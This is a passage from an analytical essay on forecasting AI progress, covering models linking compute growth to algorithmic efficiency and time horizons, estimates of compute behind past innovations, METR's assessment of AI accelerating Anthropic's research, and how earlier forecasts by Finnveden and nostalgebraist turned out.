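Here A is the efficiency of current methods, E is the compute spent on experiments, and dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. The larger β is, the more each improvement adds to the difficulty of finding the next. After a while, efficiency settles into this pattern:

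growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

In this model, A grows by a steady percentage each year only if experiments (E) keep growing. If E stops growing, A still rises, but in proportion to t^(1/β), so its percentage gain shrinks each year.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Because compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute doubles half as often, time horizons also double half as often. Suppose compute now grows fivefold a year, efficiency grows threefold a year and time horizons double every seven months. If compute doubled half as often, it would grow 2.2-fold a year, efficiency would grow 1.7-fold a year and time horizons would double every 14 months. In the ninefold example,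 the steady part would fall from 2.4 to 1.56 over two years.

Researchers tested part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members share the same methods but differ in compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after an adjustment for overtraining. The largest models fell slightly below the line, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

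In one forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. On this path, a model that completes month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps growing at the old rate. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the slow period.

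These dates already look too late. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026. A month of work, about 167 hours, is fewer than four doublings away, which would take a little over two years even at the old pace. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, but the model would have to be badly wrong about the present for 2033 to be right. The relationship between compute and progress could still hold even if the dates are wrong.

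Estimates of the compute used for past discoveries only partly support that relationship. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. Nine innovations took a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a model.

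Among the remaining innovations, the compute used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of an innovation nearly doubled annually. This could be because ideas were getting harder to find, or because researchers ran larger experiments as they got more chips. Barnett finds that larger experiments and more chips went together.

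Barnett's other main result suggests that good ideas don't always need much compute. Researchers could still have made about half of the 36 innovations if nobody had been allowed to use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Progress is therefore less likely to slow exactly in proportion to compute. The estimates leave out failed experiments, earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests at full scale, so finding the innovations took more compute than the estimates show. They also exclude post-training and the unpublished methods of the leading companies. If the trend continues, the median innovation that needs real training runs will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, roughly three times what GPT-3 took.

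### When scale-dependent gains distort a forecast

Slower compute growth would also reduce the benefit of existing scale-dependent techniques. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines how much such techniques inflate estimates of future progress.

This matters for the question of whether AI systems could make AI research accelerate without more chips, which Davidson calls a software intelligence explosion. Forecasters often answer it with a ratio:

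r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the simplest models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. (In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, r corresponds to λ / β.) If past efficiency gains depended on growing compute, r looks higher than it would be with a fixed supply of chips.

Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each new model with their own recent methods. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better methods in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To get a fairer figure, the company can train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. The old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, so the gain is 2.5-fold. This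 correction lowers r by about a quarter, which moves r below 1 only if the first estimate was between 1 and about 1.3.

The distortion shrinks further if companies make the comparison more often. At fivefold growth a year, compute rises only about 1.5-fold in three months, so a new technique has little time to become more valuable before the company measures it. But Davidson is guessing at what companies do, and asks them to publish the data. Outsiders who study a decade of published models can't avoid the distortion this way, because compute grew enormously over that decade. Even with the right value of r, a forecaster has to lower a forecast of ability if compute stalls, because older techniques would stop gaining value too.

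### How much do AI systems contribute to finding new methods?

The basic version of Whitfill and colleagues' model treats experimental compute as the only limit on progress, so it has no role for researchers, human or artificial. In an appendix they add labour as a second input, so AI systems that do research could speed up progress without faster growth in compute. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence so far that this speed-up has begun.

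METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's Spanish-language report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attribute about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI but stress that this share is very uncertain. If it means four-fifths of the added speed, and the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

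AI systems mostly assist Anthropic's researchers and rarely make discoveries on their own, although METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings. He wrote that AI is speeding up research "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

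Making researchers more productive speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because they still have to wait for experiments. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a 1.6-fold rise in productivity would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If the same relationship held for larger changes, AI would have to make researchers about six times as productive to double the pace. By October, Anthropic's staff had reported effects of up to 12-fold in informal polls, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. An earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

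Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate of a doubled pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the data.

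McCandlish defended Anthropic's heavy redactions partly by arguing that describing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. This suggests that at least some of the speed-up comes from specific methods others could copy. If so, the same methods could later raise efficiency at other companies, and a forecaster would have to avoid counting those gains as a second discovery.

A faster search changes the forecast even if every gain is one-time. In the example with random corrections, doubling the rate at which researchers find them raises the chance of at least one in two years from 39 to 63 percent. But if only a limited number remain, researchers will also run out of them sooner. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several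 times during the assessment.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

We can test these methods on past forecasts, such as one Lukas Finnveden made in December 2020. He plotted the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions against their loss and extended the curves. He concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, and would more likely than not arrive after a 100,000-fold to million-fold increase. He thought better methods might reduce the compute needed about tenfold.

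Models reached high scores on these tests with much less compute than Finnveden forecast. GPT-4 used perhaps 60 times as much compute as GPT-3, and OpenAI reported in 2023 that it answered about 95 percent of HellaSwag's questions correctly, compared with 79 percent for GPT-3. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than about 300 times GPT-3's compute, and tests of that kind are now too easy for them. Finnveden's allowance for better methods was therefore too small by a factor of at least 30, though some of the later scores probably reflect training aimed at the tests.

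Evidence available in 2020 suggested that the scores could rise without so much compute. Google's T5, a much smaller model than GPT-3, had already come close to human performance on SuperGLUE, one of the benchmarks Finnveden used, after training on its tasks. A high score was also weaker evidence of usefulness than it seemed. People often disagree about the right answers to such questions, so matching the average human score is not very hard, and the tests leave out much of what a job involves, such as deciding which sources to trust.

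In July 2022, soon after DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, nostalgebraist argued that text had replaced model size as the main limit on language models. He argued that developers might be running out of general text, although the published evidence was too vague to be sure. He thought there was far too little specialised text, such as code.

He was right that developers would need much more text. Within two years, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as DeepMind used for Chinchilla, and high-quality text did become scarce. But his argument relied on DeepMind's published coefficients, which made GPT-3's shortage of text look almost twice as harmful as it does under the corrected formula. Developers also got around the limit in ways the formula doesn't cover, including synthetic text, repeated passes over the same text and reinforcement learning on problems with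 checkable answers. Code became one of the areas where models improved most, although he had expected the shortage to be worst there.

More recent forecasts have also been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a writer who now works at METR revisits predictions for all of 2026 published on 14 January and finds, about a month later, that the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration before the assessment.

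People are more likely to revisit a forecast after a surprise, so these examples don't prove that forecasters should always raise their estimates. Extrapolation has failed in the other direction too. Extending Kaplan and colleagues' rule far beyond their experiments led developers to build models that were much too large. People who expected models to keep improving have generally done better than those who predicted which method would produce the improvement.

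The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a new gain as it happens. Mythos scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's index than Opus 4.6 had two months earlier, a rise that would previously have taken about six months. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives two of Anthropic's estimates of the trend, which differ in when they assume the pace changed. If it changed with Opus 4.5, in late 2025, the rate rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changed with Opus 4.6, the rate rose more than fourfold, to 67.4 points a year.

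Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke, a catch-up with competitors or an unusually large increase in training compute, any of which would have made the jump temporary. METR later used more models and six more months of data to estimate a 1.9-fold acceleration, which is close to the lower of Anthropic's two figures. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A forecaster who dismissed the jump as a one-time gain would therefore have missed a real acceleration, while one who extended the steepest line would have expected more than twice the progress that followed.
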